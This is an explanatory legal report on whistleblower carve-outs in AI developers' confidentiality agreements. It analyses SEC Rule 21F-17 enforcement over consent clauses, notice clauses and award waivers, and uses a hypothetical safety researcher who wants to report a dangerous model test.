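# Whistleblower carve-outs in AI developers' confidentiality agreements: defects in the wording and which authorities it covers

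## What a carve-out does, and how the SEC judges its wording

In a confidentiality agreement, a worker promises not to disclose an employer's non-public information. Employers in many industries ask for one when a job starts, and some ask for another when it ends, in the separation agreement an employee signs to receive severance pay. AI developers have ordinary reasons to want these promises, since a rival would pay well for unreleased models or training methods. But the promises also cover information the public might badly need, such as the results of a failed safety test.

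Such agreements therefore usually contain a carve-out, a sentence that exempts certain reports, mostly those to government authorities, from the duty of silence. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the sale of shares and other investments, has since 2015 penalised companies whose agreements discourage people from contacting it, and corporate lawyers now draft carve-outs with those cases in mind. The issue reached AI developers in 2024, when whistleblowers complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements. But the SEC enforces securities law. An employee who thinks a model is dangerous may want to warn a different body about something unrelated to investors, and it is far from clear that a carve-out written for the SEC covers her.

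### The parts of a confidentiality agreement

What a confidentiality agreement covers depends mostly on its definition of confidential information. Drafters typically define it broadly, to include all non-public information about the business, in any form and whether or not it is marked secret. For a safety researcher at an AI developer, that includes the result of every internal test she runs.

The confidentiality clause then forbids the worker to disclose any of this to third parties. Third parties include journalists and government departments, so a ban without an exception covers a report to the authorities as well as a leak to a competitor. Some agreements explicitly forbid contact with the authorities. *United States Securities and Exchange Commission v. Collector's Coffee Inc. et al* (Marrero, 2021), a ruling by a federal district judge in New York, quotes an agreement in which investors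 promised not to contact "governmental or administrative agencies or enforcement bodies" to prompt an investigation of the company.

A non-disparagement clause is a separate promise not to make negative statements about the company, and it often covers true statements as well as false ones. A worker could keep every secret and still break it, for instance by telling an official that managers ignore safety staff. The remedies clause sets out what the company may do about a breach. The company may ask a court to stop the disclosure, claim damages or, in some separation agreements, take back the severance pay. The worker weighs these consequences before she contacts anyone, so a clause can keep her quiet even if the company never sues.

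The carve-out usually comes late in the document and often opens with "Nothing in this agreement prohibits". It names a recipient (whom the worker may report to), a subject, and an act, such as filing a complaint or handing over documents, and it may add conditions. "Nothing in this agreement" makes an exception to both the non-disparagement and confidentiality clauses, while "nothing in this section" may make an exception to only one of them. Permission to "communicate" with an agency leaves some doubt about whether the worker may attach documents such as test logs.

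### Three specimens and one researcher

The three carve-outs below are constructed examples. No company wrote them, though each imitates a familiar style of drafting.

- **Specimen A:** "Nothing here prohibits me from reporting possible securities law violations to the SEC."
- **Specimen B:** "I may file a charge with any federal, state or local agency charged with enforcing any law."
- **Specimen C:** "I may disclose Confidential Information only as permitted by law."

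Suppose a safety researcher at a privately held AI developer tests a model shortly before its release and finds that it gives an untrained person usable help with a dangerous pathogen. Her managers have seen the result and intend to release the model anyway. She knows of no law that the release would break. She wants to send the result to an AI safety institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, such as the UK AI Security Institute or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). This would be a danger report, meaning a report of a serious risk to the public, whether or not it involves a breach of law.

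Specimen A is clear and narrow. If the company has told investors that the model passed its safety tests, her result may be evidence that it misled them, and she can take that to the SEC. Without such a statement to investors, Specimen A doesn't help her, because a result about a pathogen is not in itself evidence of a securities violation. The confidentiality clause forbids her to write to an AI safety institute, and Specimen A doesn't lift that ban because it covers only reports to the SEC.

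Specimen B looks much more generous because it refers to any agency and any law, but it covers only filing a charge. A worker files a charge when she brings a discrimination complaint to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, and an email to a team of model evaluators is hardly that. The recipient must also be an agency "charged with enforcing" a law, which is an awkward way to describe a body whose job is to evaluate models. And "federal, state or local" is American wording that does not fit a British institute.

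Specimen C is savings language, a general phrase meant to keep a broad clause lawful without stating what it allows. It doesn't specify who may receive a disclosure or what the disclosure may be about. The ban still applies unless some statute protects the researcher's disclosure. She would need a lawyer to find out whether one does, and even the lawyer might not be sure. The word "only" adds to the problem because a nervous reader will take the sentence as a further restriction.

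### The text of Rule 21F-17(a)

The SEC's power over this wording comes from the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American financial reform after the 2008 crisis. Section 922(a) of the act added Section 21F to the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, creating a programme that pays whistleblowers. A person who volunteers original information that leads to sanctions of more than $1 million receives between 10 and 30 per cent of the money collected, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The SEC adopted Rule 21F-17 in 2011 to carry out Section 21F, according to the law-firm blog Regulatory Oversight.

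Paragraph (a) of *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, as codified in the eCFR, says that "No person may take any action to impede an individual" who wants to communicate directly with SEC staff "about a possible securities law violation". This includes "enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement" with respect to such communications. The only exception is for agreements about information related to a lawyer's representation of a client. Paragraph (b) adds that if an employee started the conversation, SEC staff may speak to her without asking her company's lawyers for consent.

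Several of these words are broad. "No person" is not limited to employers, let alone to listed companies, "any action" includes more than contracts, and "possible" means that the individual need not be right. But the end of the sentence limits the rule to communication with the SEC about securities law, so the rule does not forbid a company to impede a letter to CAISI about a pathogen.

The rule also doesn't let the worker sue. Only the SEC can bring an enforcement action for a violation, according to its public guidance page *Whistleblower Protections* (2024). A worker who has signed an agreement that may violate the rule can send the SEC a copy as a tip, but SEC staff cannot give her legal advice about it.

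### How the SEC applies the rule

The key word in the rule is "impede", and the SEC does not need to find an employee who read the clause and stayed silent. SEC staff state on the same page that an attempt to impede may violate the rule "even if unsuccessful", because it undermines what Congress wanted from the programme. These are the views of the staff of the SEC's whistleblower office, which the five-member Commission that heads the agency has neither approved nor disapproved. The SEC's orders take the same approach. Newville (2023), in *Words Matter*, observed that the SEC was bringing cases without any affirmative act to stop a report, and advised companies to keep closely to language that the SEC had approved in earlier cases, since even a small departure could be costly.

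The SEC needs little beyond an agreement's text to find a violation, as a May 2026 case shows. The shoe retailer Foot Locker had used separation agreements containing an award waiver, a term under which the employee gives up any payment a government programme would make for a report. As Regulatory Oversight describes the order, the SEC found a violation regardless of whether Foot Locker had tried to enforce the waiver or whether the waiver had deterred anyone from reporting. Foot Locker had removed the waiver from its templates by June 2024, before SEC staff first contacted it. This earned it some credit in the settlement, but the SEC still penalised it for the agreements already signed.

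The staff apply the standard to more than contracts. According to the SEC page, codes of conduct, compliance manuals and training materials can violate the rule, as can a document that permits reports in one place and restricts them in another. Conduct alone may also violate it. The SEC charged a company president who threatened during an investigation to fire employees who talked to the agency, and a company co-founder who cut off an employee's access to the firm's computer systems after the employee raised concerns about inflated customer numbers.

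The rule covers private companies, which is important for AI developers whose shares do not trade on an exchange. A private company sells securities whenever it raises money from investors, and it can still mislead them. The SEC's list of cases includes one from September 2023 against Monolith Resources, which the agency described as privately held, over its separation agreements. According to the SEC's *In re Foot Locker* (2026), Foot Locker's shares traded in New York until Dick's Sporting Goods bought it in September 2025, so it was no longer a listed company in its own right when the SEC acted on agreements from earlier years.

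### The enforcement record

Fiscal 2024, which ended in September 2024, was the SEC's busiest year so far for actions over attempts to impede whistleblower reporting. The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *GAO Report Highlights Federal Protections for Whistleblowers* reports figures from the Government Accountability Office, the investigative arm of Congress: 11 such actions that year, and 32 between the programme's start in 2011 and November 2024. Mondaq's *Top Takeaways From The Annual Report On The SEC's Whistleblower Program* calls the 11 a record and double the previous year's total. Seven of the 11 were settlements with public companies that the SEC announced on 9 September 2024.

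The pace of settlements then slowed. The SEC's list, last reviewed in April 2025, has 34 entries, the two most recent from December 2024 and January 2025. Foot Locker's settlement on 22 May 2026 was the first since then, as Debevoise & Plimpton's *SEC Blows the Whistle on Foot Locker* (2026) points out, and the first under the SEC's current chairman, Paul Atkins. It brings the total to at least 35. The exact total is harder to establish because the SEC's report to Congress for fiscal 2025 covers awards and tips in some detail but gives no count of actions against companies that impeded reports. The next report came out in November 2026, and Smoak's *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (2026) also found it "thin on details".

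Part of the drop reflects a general decline in SEC enforcement. The National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* counts 583 enforcement actions of all kinds in fiscal 2024, 456 in fiscal 2025 and 348 in fiscal 2026. The total fell by about 40 per cent over two years, and the known cases about impeding fell by much more. Companies may have fixed their templates after the 2024 wave, or the SEC may have lost interest in the subject, but the totals don't show which. Regulatory Oversight treats Foot Locker as a sign of continuity between administrations. One settlement in sixteen months is weak evidence for that, though it does show that the SEC has not abandoned its reading of the rule. The award programme is clearly still active. Smoak reports 65 awards worth more than $158 million in fiscal 2026, up from 48 awards worth about $60 million the year before.

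### What settlements can prove

All of this describes how the SEC reads its own rule, and a sceptical employer can reply that an agency's reading is not the law. Regulatory Oversight objects that every one of these enforcement actions has ended in a settlement, so no court has decided whether the wording at issue impedes anyone.

The objection has force, because companies settle for reasons that have little to do with the merits. Foot Locker neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings. The National Law Review's *SEC Rescinds No-Deny Policy, Allowing Settling Parties to Dispute Allegations* (2026) quotes SEC commissioner Hester Peirce, who wrote in 2024 that the cost of litigating against the government makes settling "the only economically viable option" for most individuals and even for many well-resourced companies. We also can't infer much from past respondents' failure to complain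 afterwards, because for more than fifty years the SEC refused to settle unless they promised not to deny the allegations in public. It dropped that condition on 18 May 2026, according to Newsfile's *SEC Rescinds Policy Regarding Denials of Settlements in Enforcement Actions* (2026), four days before it announced the Foot Locker case.

A company could also make a serious argument from the rule's text. The two actions the rule names, enforcing a confidentiality agreement and threatening to enforce one, both happen after somebody has signed. An employer who has staff sign a template and never invokes it has done neither. The SEC has to argue that "including" introduces examples, not a complete list, and that getting the signature is itself an "action to impede". On the wording alone, the SEC's reading seems stronger, since "any action" is very broad. It also fits the rule's purpose, because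 a clause that deters every report never needs to be enforced. But a judge might still require more than a signed template, particularly if the template contains a carve-out.

### SEC v. Collector's Coffee

Not every case has settled. Six of the 34 entries on the SEC's list are lawsuits in federal court, and in one of those, against Collector's Coffee and its founder Mykalai Kontilai, the court ruled on Rule 21F-17.

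The facts were extreme. In *United States Securities and Exchange Commission v. Collector's Coffee Inc. et al*, a later decision in the same case, Marrero (2025) recounts that the company raised nearly $30 million from about 200 investors for a collectibles marketplace, and that there was no evidence any of its ventures earned revenue. When investors complained in 2015, the company bought back their shares in return for a promise not to contact the authorities. In 2017 it settled a fraud suit by two other investors, who agreed not to communicate with any regulator, including the SEC, in exchange for getting their $1.5 million back.

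That second agreement contained a carve-out of sorts. The text that Marrero quotes left both sides free to obey a subpoena or a similar compulsory demand from a regulator. So the investors could answer if the government forced them to, but they could not volunteer anything. When SEC staff approached them, they cited the settlement and declined to talk, as the clause required, and they cooperated only once subpoenas arrived. Collector's Coffee sued them for breach of contract anyway, and told other investors about the lawsuit.

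The SEC sued the company in May 2019 and later added a claim under Rule 21F-17. The defendants argued that the SEC had no authority to make the rule, that the rule violated the First Amendment, and that in any case it could not protect investors, who had never been employees. Outside the case, Bishop also questions the SEC's authority in *Does The SEC's Jurisdiction Really Extend To Any Person?*, where he doubts that the rule can bind everyone. The court rejected the challenges to the rule in July 2021. Its reasoning, as excerpted in JD Supra's *Still More On Whether The SEC Exceeded Its Authority*, begins with the point that Congress defined a whistleblower as "any individual", not any employee.

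On 17 November 2021 Marrero granted the SEC summary judgment, a ruling without trial, because the parties did not dispute the facts that mattered. He relied on two of those facts: the defendants had made agreements that expressly prevented investors from communicating with the SEC about violations, and they had then sued over such communications and advertised the suit to discourage more. He wrote that these were "undoubtedly" actions to impede, especially as the rule explicitly mentions enforcement.

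One federal court has upheld the rule against a statutory and a constitutional challenge, applied it to a private company, and held that an express ban followed by a lawsuit violates it. The company lost despite the subpoena exception, which the opinion quotes but does not discuss.

The ruling does not settle the dispute about employment templates. No employee was involved, and the agreements were individually negotiated with people who already suspected fraud. The court did not have to consider an award waiver, a duty to notify the employer, or a vague carve-out of the kind in Specimen C. The judge decided the motion from the parties' letters and spent a single paragraph on whether the conduct broke the rule. A district court's ruling also does not bind other judges. Proskauer's *SDNY Confidentiality Agreement Impeded Investors from Whistleblowing* concludes from the case that companies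 must include clear carve-outs for reports to the SEC and other regulators. That is sensible advice, but the court did not hold that companies must include them.

It is less clear whether the contract alone would have been enough. The 2021 opinion lists the agreements and the lawsuit together and then finds liability, but Marrero's 2025 summary treats them separately, saying that the agreements prevented communication "in violation of Rule 21F-17" and that the lawsuit was also a violation. The 2015 agreement also supports this reading, since the SEC's claim covered it while the company's lawsuit concerned only the 2017 one. This is decent support for the SEC's view that signing can be the offence, at least where the contract openly forbids contact with the agency. Foot Locker's agreements, by contrast, expressly allowed staff to file charges with government agencies, including the SEC, and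 took away only the reward. An employer with wording like that could fairly argue that Collector's Coffee was a different case.

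## Clauses that require notice to the employer or its consent

Some agreements allow a worker to report but require her to involve her employer, unlike the Collector's Coffee agreements, which barred investors from contacting the SEC at all. She may have to get the company's consent first, notify it before or after she reports, or tell it when an agency contacts her. These duties differ in how much the company learns and when, which affects what it can do about the report.

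### Consent before a report

A worker bound by a consent clause has to tell the company what she wants to disclose and to whom, then wait for an answer. The company then knows her name and her subject, and it can start on its defence before the agency knows there is anything to investigate. If the company refuses or doesn't answer, she must either stay silent or break the agreement. If it suspects that she will go ahead anyway, it can ask a court for an injunction forbidding the disclosure.

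The SEC's first case over a confidentiality agreement concerned a clause requiring the employer's consent. When the engineering contractor KBR looked into internal complaints, its investigators had witnesses, including the employees who had complained, sign a form at the start of the interview. The form, reproduced in the SEC's *In the Matter of KBR, Inc* (2015), barred them from discussing the interview or its subject "without the prior authorization of the Law Department" and warned that they could lose their jobs if they did. The SEC objected to the wording alone, as it later did with Foot Locker, and knew of no one the form had stopped from reporting.

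KBR paid $130,000 and agreed to try to contact everyone in the United States who had signed the form since August 2011 to tell them that they did not need permission to make a report. It had already rewritten the form, which now says that workers need no authorisation and are "not required to notify the company" that they have made a report. KBR's chief executive, Stuart Bradie, said the company had never prevented anyone from reporting to the SEC.

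A staff manual can also contain a consent rule. According to the SEC (2021), the compliance manual of the broker-dealer Guggenheim Securities prohibited employees from initiating contact with any regulator without approval from the legal or compliance department, and the firm repeated this rule in annual training. The ban covered "any subject matter that might be discussed with a Regulator", as quoted in Proskauer's *SEC Alleges Employer's Compliance Manual Violates Rule 21F-17*. Guggenheim paid $208,912. Most companies have a good reason to control who speaks to regulators on their behalf, and an AI developer with a government-affairs team will probably have a policy on this. Such a policy becomes a problem when it doesn't distinguish between employees speaking for the company and employees speaking for themselves.

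The cash-transport company Brink's had less excuse. Its American division made new employees promise not to give confidential information to any third party without written authorisation from an executive officer. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of The Brink's Company* (2022), an outside lawyer sent Brink's a memo two days after the KBR order, describing the case and recommending a carve-out. About a week later, the company's Texas lawyers revised the template without adding the carve-out. They instead added $75,000 in liquidated damages, a sum fixed in advance for any breach, plus the company's legal fees.

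Brink's used that version for four years. It hired roughly 2,000 to 3,000 people a year in the United States and nearly all of them signed, which suggests a total of 8,000 to 12,000 agreements. The penalty for violating Rule 21F-17(a) was $400,000, or about $33 to $50 per agreement, while an employee who breached the agreement could have owed $75,000.

The SEC's main objection in Brink's was that employees had to choose between identifying themselves to the company as whistleblowers and risking the $75,000. A request for permission identifies the employee even if the company always grants it, so the same objection applies to clauses that require only notice. The replacement clause that Brink's had to adopt accordingly lets employees give documents to government agencies "without notice to or approval from the Company", and frees them from financial penalties for doing so.

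### Notice before a report

Under an advance-notice clause, the company learns the same facts as early as it would under a consent clause, but it has to persuade a court to stop the disclosure and can't simply refuse permission. Meanwhile, it can cut off the worker's access to files or ask her colleagues what she has been working on.

BlueLinx, an Atlanta distributor of building products, required notice to the company in its severance agreements. About eighteen employees signed early versions, one of which allowed disclosure only when "compelled by law and after notice to BlueLinx". The company revised its forms in 2013, and about 160 more people signed the new version. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of BlueLinx Holdings Inc* (2016), the new confidentiality clause allowed legally required disclosures only if the employee first wrote to the legal department "in time to permit the Company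 to seek an appropriate protective order". A protective order is a court order that limits who may see a document or what they may do with it.

Read strictly, that notice duty applied only to compelled disclosures, and the clause banned voluntary ones unless the company had authorised them. Another sentence in the same agreements let employees file a charge with the SEC "if applicable law requires that Employee be permitted to do so". An employee could therefore apparently file a complaint, but it was unclear whether she could attach company documents to it. The SEC didn't try to resolve this. It found that BlueLinx had required notice before any disclosure to third parties without expressly exempting the SEC, and that employees therefore had to identify themselves as whistleblowers or risk losing their severance pay.

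BlueLinx paid a $265,000 penalty, but we can't tell how much of it was for the notice duty. The agreements also contained an award waiver, which the SEC's *Company Paying Penalty for Violating Key Whistleblower Protection Rule* (2016) puts first. BlueLinx had to add a clause allowing employees to communicate with any government agency, and to provide documents, "without notice to the Company". It also had to try to contact the former employees who had signed the old agreements.

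### Notice after a report

If the worker has to notify the company only after she reports, the company can't prevent the first disclosure, but it still learns early in the investigation who made the report. It can then hire lawyers, interview witnesses before the agency does, and ask a court to forbid further disclosures. It can also retaliate, which may be illegal but is much easier once it knows who reported. The worker knows this when she decides whether to report.

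The SEC's position on this variant is harder to document. KBR's rewritten form rules out a duty to give notice after a report, but KBR wrote that text itself, and the SEC's finding against the company concerned the need for permission. The closest precedent is probably the case against the investment firm Two Sigma, whose separation agreements made departing staff state that they had not filed a complaint with any government agency. Anyone who had filed one could not honestly sign, and refusing to sign would reveal the complaint. The National Law Review quotes the SEC's finding that the requirement "in effect, could identify whistleblowers" and deprive them of payments after they left. The SEC found a violation even though the agreements contained a carve-out for good-faith reports. A duty to tell the employer about a report would identify whistleblowers even more directly, so the SEC would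 very likely object to it too.

### Notice when an agency makes contact

Sometimes the agency contacts the worker first, by phone, letter or subpoena. If she has to tell her employer, it learns that an investigation exists, roughly what it is about, and which of its workers the investigators want to hear from.

The video game publisher Activision Blizzard used separation agreements that required notice to the company between 2016 and 2021, according to the SEC's *Activision Blizzard to Pay $35 Million for Failing to Maintain Disclosure Controls* (2023). A former employee had to notify the company "of a disclosure obligation or request within one business day" after learning of it, as quoted in *The SEC Levels Up*, Peirce's (2023) dissent from the settlement. The company could then "take all steps it deems to be appropriate to prevent or limit the disclosure", as quoted in Bryan Cave Leighton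 Paisner's *Employment Agreements in the SEC's Cross-Hairs* (2023).

That law firm misreads the clause as requiring one day's warning before a complaint. The day began when the former employee learned of a request for information, and Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2023) correctly calls the duty "after-the-fact". A person who wrote to the SEC on her own initiative therefore did not have to tell Activision that she had done so. But SEC staff who take a tip seriously usually have questions, and a question from them is a request for information, which she would have had to report to Activision within one business day. So the clause probably would have exposed her at the first follow-up.

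Activision's agreement also had an express carve-out, and a better one than any of the three specimens. It stated that nothing in the agreement prevented the employee from "communicating or filing a charge with government or regulatory entities", and it named the SEC as an example. The SEC still found a violation. This makes sense because the carve-out did not remove the duty to notify Activision, and a former employee could obey both terms by talking to the SEC and telling Activision about it.

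Activision's $35 million penalty covered both the whistleblower violation and a charge that the company failed to maintain disclosure controls, the procedures by which information reaches the people who decide what investors must know. In this case the information was employees' complaints about workplace misconduct. The SEC did not divide the penalty between the two violations, but KBR, BlueLinx and Brink's paid between $130,000 and $400,000, so the whistleblower violation probably accounts for a small part of the total.

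Sidley pointed out that the SEC had gone further here than in earlier cases, which had involved express restrictions on contact with agencies or deterrents such as award waivers. The SEC did so again in 2024 with the investment adviser GQG. Cohen & Buckmann's *The SEC Is Serious About the Whistleblower Protection Rule* (2024) explains that some of GQG's terms required employees to tell the firm about requests or subpoenas from the SEC, or to help the firm seek a protective order.

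Peirce thought the Activision finding was wrong. She argued that the rule forbids impeding communication with the SEC, whereas a notice clause concerns communication with the company, and a former employee can comply with the clause while still talking to the SEC. She also objected that the SEC never explained how the clause impeded anyone. It said only that the language "undermines the purpose" of the rule, and the rule does not ban everything that might discourage a report.

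Peirce is right that the SEC didn't explain its position, though it could have borrowed a decent explanation from BlueLinx, that notice forces people to identify themselves. Her main argument is harder to accept for this clause. By her own account, the former employee also had to avoid interfering with the company's efforts to protect its information from disclosure. Those efforts would be directed at the material the SEC had asked for, so the clause affected more than a conversation between the employee and Activision. A clause that required only notice would be a closer question, and a judge might well find her reading persuasive.

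### The employer's reasons for wanting notice

Employers have reasons for these clauses beyond catching whistleblowers. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner explains the Activision duty as a chance to seek a protective order to keep trade secrets from becoming public. An AI developer could add that a test log may reveal how it trains its models, an email thread may contain its lawyers' advice, or a transcript of a failed pathogen test may help someone make the pathogen. Once an employee has sent such a file, nobody can take it back. Early notice also gives the company a chance to fix the problem, and under New York's whistleblower statute, workers are generally expected to try to tell their employer before they go to a public body.

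The argument that notice protects trade secrets is strongest for subpoenas in a lawsuit, where a judge can issue a protective order that binds the opposing party. A researcher who voluntarily reports to an agency is not part of a lawsuit, so about the only thing a company with advance notice can ask a court for is an order against her. Advance notice of a voluntary report is therefore mainly useful for stopping it, whatever the drafter intended.

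A developer can protect most of its legitimate interests without learning that a report exists. It can use the carve-out to ask workers to label trade secrets as confidential and to send them through the agency's secure channel if it has one. American freedom-of-information law exempts trade secrets from release, so a label helps the agency withhold them. These measures offer less protection when the recipient has no secure channel or has weaker confidentiality rules.

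Legal advice is easier to handle, because the carve-out can exclude confidential communications with the company's lawyers, and Rule 21F-17(a) allows this. The exclusion has to be narrow, though. Copying a lawyer into an email does not make a test result privileged, and a researcher who isn't sure what is excluded will leave too much out of a report.

The company can mark hazardous files in advance, such as model weights, working exploit code and the model's actual answers about the pathogen, and require that they be sent only by an approved secure method. The researcher could immediately send the score, the design of the test and the managers' decision, so that evaluators would know what else to request. The risk is that a company marks everything. Marked files also should not be banned from reports altogether, at least from reports to the SEC, because the clauses that BlueLinx and Brink's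 had to adopt specifically allow employees to provide documents. The marking should control how a file reaches the agency, and the worker should decide whether to send it.

### Notice in a small safety team

Suppose that the safety researcher's agreement contains a notice requirement like BlueLinx's, and that it applies to her report to an AI safety institute. Suppose also that the company, unusually, lets a lawyer give the notice without naming her.

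This helps her very little, because the notice has to describe the information she intends to disclose, or the company would not know what to protect. If it mentions the pathogen test and five people worked on that test, the company has five suspects. It will see from access logs which of them copied the results last week, and her managers may remember who objected to the release. An unsigned notice about price lists at Brink's American division, which had 11,000 employees, would have left far more suspects. She could make the description vaguer, but then the company would ask her lawyer for details.

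The delay also hurts her, because she wants the institute to see the result before the release, and the company could release the model while the lawyers are still arguing over a protective order.

An employee can't count on the SEC's orders to remove a duty to notify her employer before she reports to other authorities. The replacement clauses at BlueLinx and Brink's allow reports to any federal, state or local agency without notice to the company. But the SEC's findings in both cases, and the statements the companies had to send to people who had signed the old agreements, concerned reports to the SEC's own staff. A developer could drop the notice requirement for the SEC and keep it for an AI safety institute, and Rule 21F-17(a) would give the SEC little basis to object.

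## Clauses that waive whistleblower awards

An employer can leave a worker free to report but make her give up any award for doing so, as Foot Locker did. At least eleven other companies that the SEC has penalised since 2016 used such waivers, and some, including BlueLinx, also restricted the reports themselves.

### What an award is worth

The SEC pays only for original information, which roughly means facts or analysis that come from the whistleblower and that the agency did not already have. A summary of newspaper stories would not qualify, but a researcher's log of a failed safety test might if it showed that her company had misled investors. Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from the SEC's Latest Enforcement Sweep* notes that once sanctions exceed $1 million, the award is 10 to 30 per cent of what the government collects. A huge judgment against a bankrupt company may therefore earn her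 very little.

If the SEC collected $50 million from an AI developer that lied to investors about its safety tests, the researcher whose tip started the case would receive between $5 million and $15 million. A waiver would cost her all of it. When she signs, she doesn't know whether there will ever be a case. But even if she puts the chance at one in twenty, she is giving up $250,000 to $750,000 in expected value, which could easily be more than her severance pay.

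The SEC pays whistleblower awards from a fund that Congress created, which it fills with sanctions it has collected. An award doesn't increase what the company owes, so a waiver saves the company money only if it makes a report less likely.

### The Foot Locker order

Between July 2020 and June 2024, about 148 departing employees signed separation agreements that waived whistleblower awards, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc* (2026). They were senior executives, directors, and staff in finance, legal, supply chain and operations, who are probably the retail employees most likely to come across a securities violation.

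The agreements' carve-out allowed the employee to file a charge with a government agency or take part in its investigation, and it named the SEC, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the Department of Justice. In the next sentence, she waived "the right to receive any award of monetary or other benefits" that resulted from the charge or investigation. She also gave up any personal relief that an agency or another person might seek on her behalf.

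Foot Locker began removing the waiver in March 2024, before SEC staff contacted it, but it missed some of its templates, and the waiver stayed in those until June. Debevoise & Plimpton say that SEC staff first contacted the company in June 2024 and that it updated the remaining forms only then. The order doesn't give a date for the contact, so it isn't clear whether Foot Locker removed the remaining waivers unprompted.

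The penalty was $148,000, or $1,000 per agreement. In earlier cases, the SEC had required companies to write to the people who signed, but this order does not require Foot Locker to do so. Some of the people who signed its agreements may therefore still believe they could never collect an award.

### Why the SEC treats a lost award as an impediment

The SEC's reasoning starts with Congress's intent. Its *In the Matter of Health Net, Inc* (2016) quotes a 2010 Senate committee report that called the minimum payout "a critical component" of the programme. The committee expected people to consider this minimum when deciding "whether to take the enormous risk of blowing the whistle". Reporting can end a career, and the 10 per cent minimum is meant to make that risk bearable. If a company removes the award, employees face the same risk without it, and some will decide not to report.

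An employer could answer that Rule 21F-17(a) forbids impeding someone "from communicating directly" with SEC staff, and that a former Foot Locker employee could still have contacted them the day she signed the waiver. The SEC's order finds "impediments to participation in the Commission's whistleblower program", which is not quite what the rule prohibits. The employee also received severance pay in return and was free to refuse it. A judge who reads the rule closely might accept this argument.

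The SEC probably has the better argument, though. To impede means to hinder as well as to block, and losing several million dollars would hinder most people from reporting. The employer also has trouble explaining what it gained from the waiver, since it would never have paid the award itself. Perhaps its lawyers copied the clause from an old form. That would make the company less blameworthy, but the employee would have the same reason to stay silent.

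Freshfields' *The Foot Locker Signal in a Fragmenting Whistleblower System* (2026) interprets the case as the government's claim that it alone may expand or shrink awards and that companies may not interfere with them. This is a little awkward for the SEC, because refusing an award may also discourage the next whistleblower. But Congress gave the SEC the job of deciding on awards, with no role for employers.

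### Earlier award waivers

The insurer Health Net used the most explicit waiver. In August 2011, after the SEC had adopted its rule, the company began asking departing employees to waive the right to apply for an award under Section 21F, citing the section by number. About 600 people signed that version. In June 2013, Health Net deleted the citation and added a carve-out that used the rule's verb, promising that nothing would "impede the employee from communicating directly" with a regulator. It kept a general waiver, "to the maximum extent permitted by law", of any money from proceedings based on what the employee told the government. The SEC found that both versions violated the rule. The carve-out's use of "impede" and the waiver's "permitted by law" limit did not fix the second version, because the employee still lost the award.

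The SEC penalized the asset manager BlackRock for the waiver alone. *In the Matter of BlackRock, Inc* (2017) acknowledges that the company's separation agreement did not prohibit former employees from talking to the SEC or any other agency. The agreement only required them to waive "incentives for reporting of misconduct", including those under the Dodd-Frank Act. BlackRock dropped the clause in March 2016 during a routine review, before SEC staff contacted it, but still paid $340,000, the same as Health Net.

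The SEC (2023) announced a $225,000 penalty against Monolith Resources, a privately held energy and technology company, over agreements it used with certain departing employees from February 2020 until March 2023. Monolith had only 236 employees, according to JD Supra's *Implications of Two Recent SEC Enforcement Actions*.

All seven companies that settled with the SEC on 9 September 2024 had used award waivers. The SEC's orders against a.k.a. Brands, AppFolio, Acadia Healthcare and TransUnion quote almost the same sentence, which the lawyers presumably took from a common form. It preserves the employee's right to file a charge but then, after the word "provided", waives "any right to share or participate in any monetary award". Davis Polk's *SEC brings whistleblower enforcement actions against seven companies* says all seven expressly allowed reports, but the SEC's *In the Matter of Acadia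 Healthcare Company, Inc* (2024) says this only of most of Acadia's agreements. Another 56 barred complaints to agencies altogether.

| Company | Agreements | Penalty | Penalty per agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health Net (2016) | About 600, plus an unstated number after June 2013 | $340,000 | Less than $570 |
| BlackRock (2017) | 1,067 | $340,000 | About $319 |
| Monolith (2023) | Not in the SEC's announcement | $225,000 | Unknown |
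| Acadia (2024) | 154, of which 98 waived awards | $1,386,000 | $9,000 |
| TransUnion (2024) | 32, of which 29 waived awards | $312,000 | $9,750 |
| Foot Locker (2026) | About 148 | $148,000 | $1,000 |

As Ceresney, June and Riewe observed in *Settled Actions Reiterate SEC's Broad Interpretation of Rule 21F-17(a) Whistleblower Impediments*, the number of agreements seems to have largely determined the 2024 penalties. The SEC may even have charged a fixed amount per agreement. TransUnion's penalty was exactly $9,750 for each of the 32 agreements described in the SEC's *In the Matter of TransUnion* (2024). ABC News' *SEC settles with 7 companies it says violated whistleblower protection rules* lists all seven penalties, and those of AppFolio, a.k.a. Brands, LSB Industries and Smart for Life are also whole multiples of $9,750. This is unlikely to be chance, although the orders mention no such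 formula.

If the SEC was setting penalties at a rate per agreement, that rate had fallen by about nine-tenths, to $1,000, by the time of Foot Locker. Foot Locker had started removing the waiver early, which may explain some of the drop, but Acadia had also begun revising its templates before the SEC contacted it, and it paid $9,000 per agreement. At $1,000 per agreement, a company that uses award waivers risks a penalty far smaller than the sanctions it might face if a signatory reported a serious fraud.

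### Private recovery and government awards

A waiver that looks much like these is lawful. An employee who accepts severance pay usually releases her own claims against the company, such as a discrimination claim. She keeps the right to file a charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, but she can agree not to collect back pay or damages if the agency wins a case on her behalf. Otherwise, the employer would pay twice for the same grievance. Some employment rights can't be waived by contract, so the drafter still has to check which claims the release covers.

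The government pays whistleblower awards for information about a wrong done to investors or taxpayers, so an employee may qualify even if she has no grievance of her own against the company.

One sentence in Health Net's 2011 agreement waived both an employee's recovery on her own claims and any whistleblower award. The employee gave up "any right to any individual monetary recovery" in a proceeding or lawsuit, which would be ordinary wording if it concerned only her own claims. But the waiver also covered "any proceeding brought based on any communication by Employee" to a government agency. That includes an SEC fraud case that began with her tip, so she would give up her award in that case.

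Foot Locker's clause may have started as a discrimination waiver. It mentions relief for a "member of a class", a phrase from group lawsuits, and someone could have turned it into an award waiver just by adding the SEC to the list of agencies. The part of Monolith's clause that the National Law Review quotes also sounds like it comes from an employment dispute, since it refers to "money damages or other individual legal or equitable relief". This explanation doesn't fit BlackRock's clause, which named the Dodd-Frank Act.

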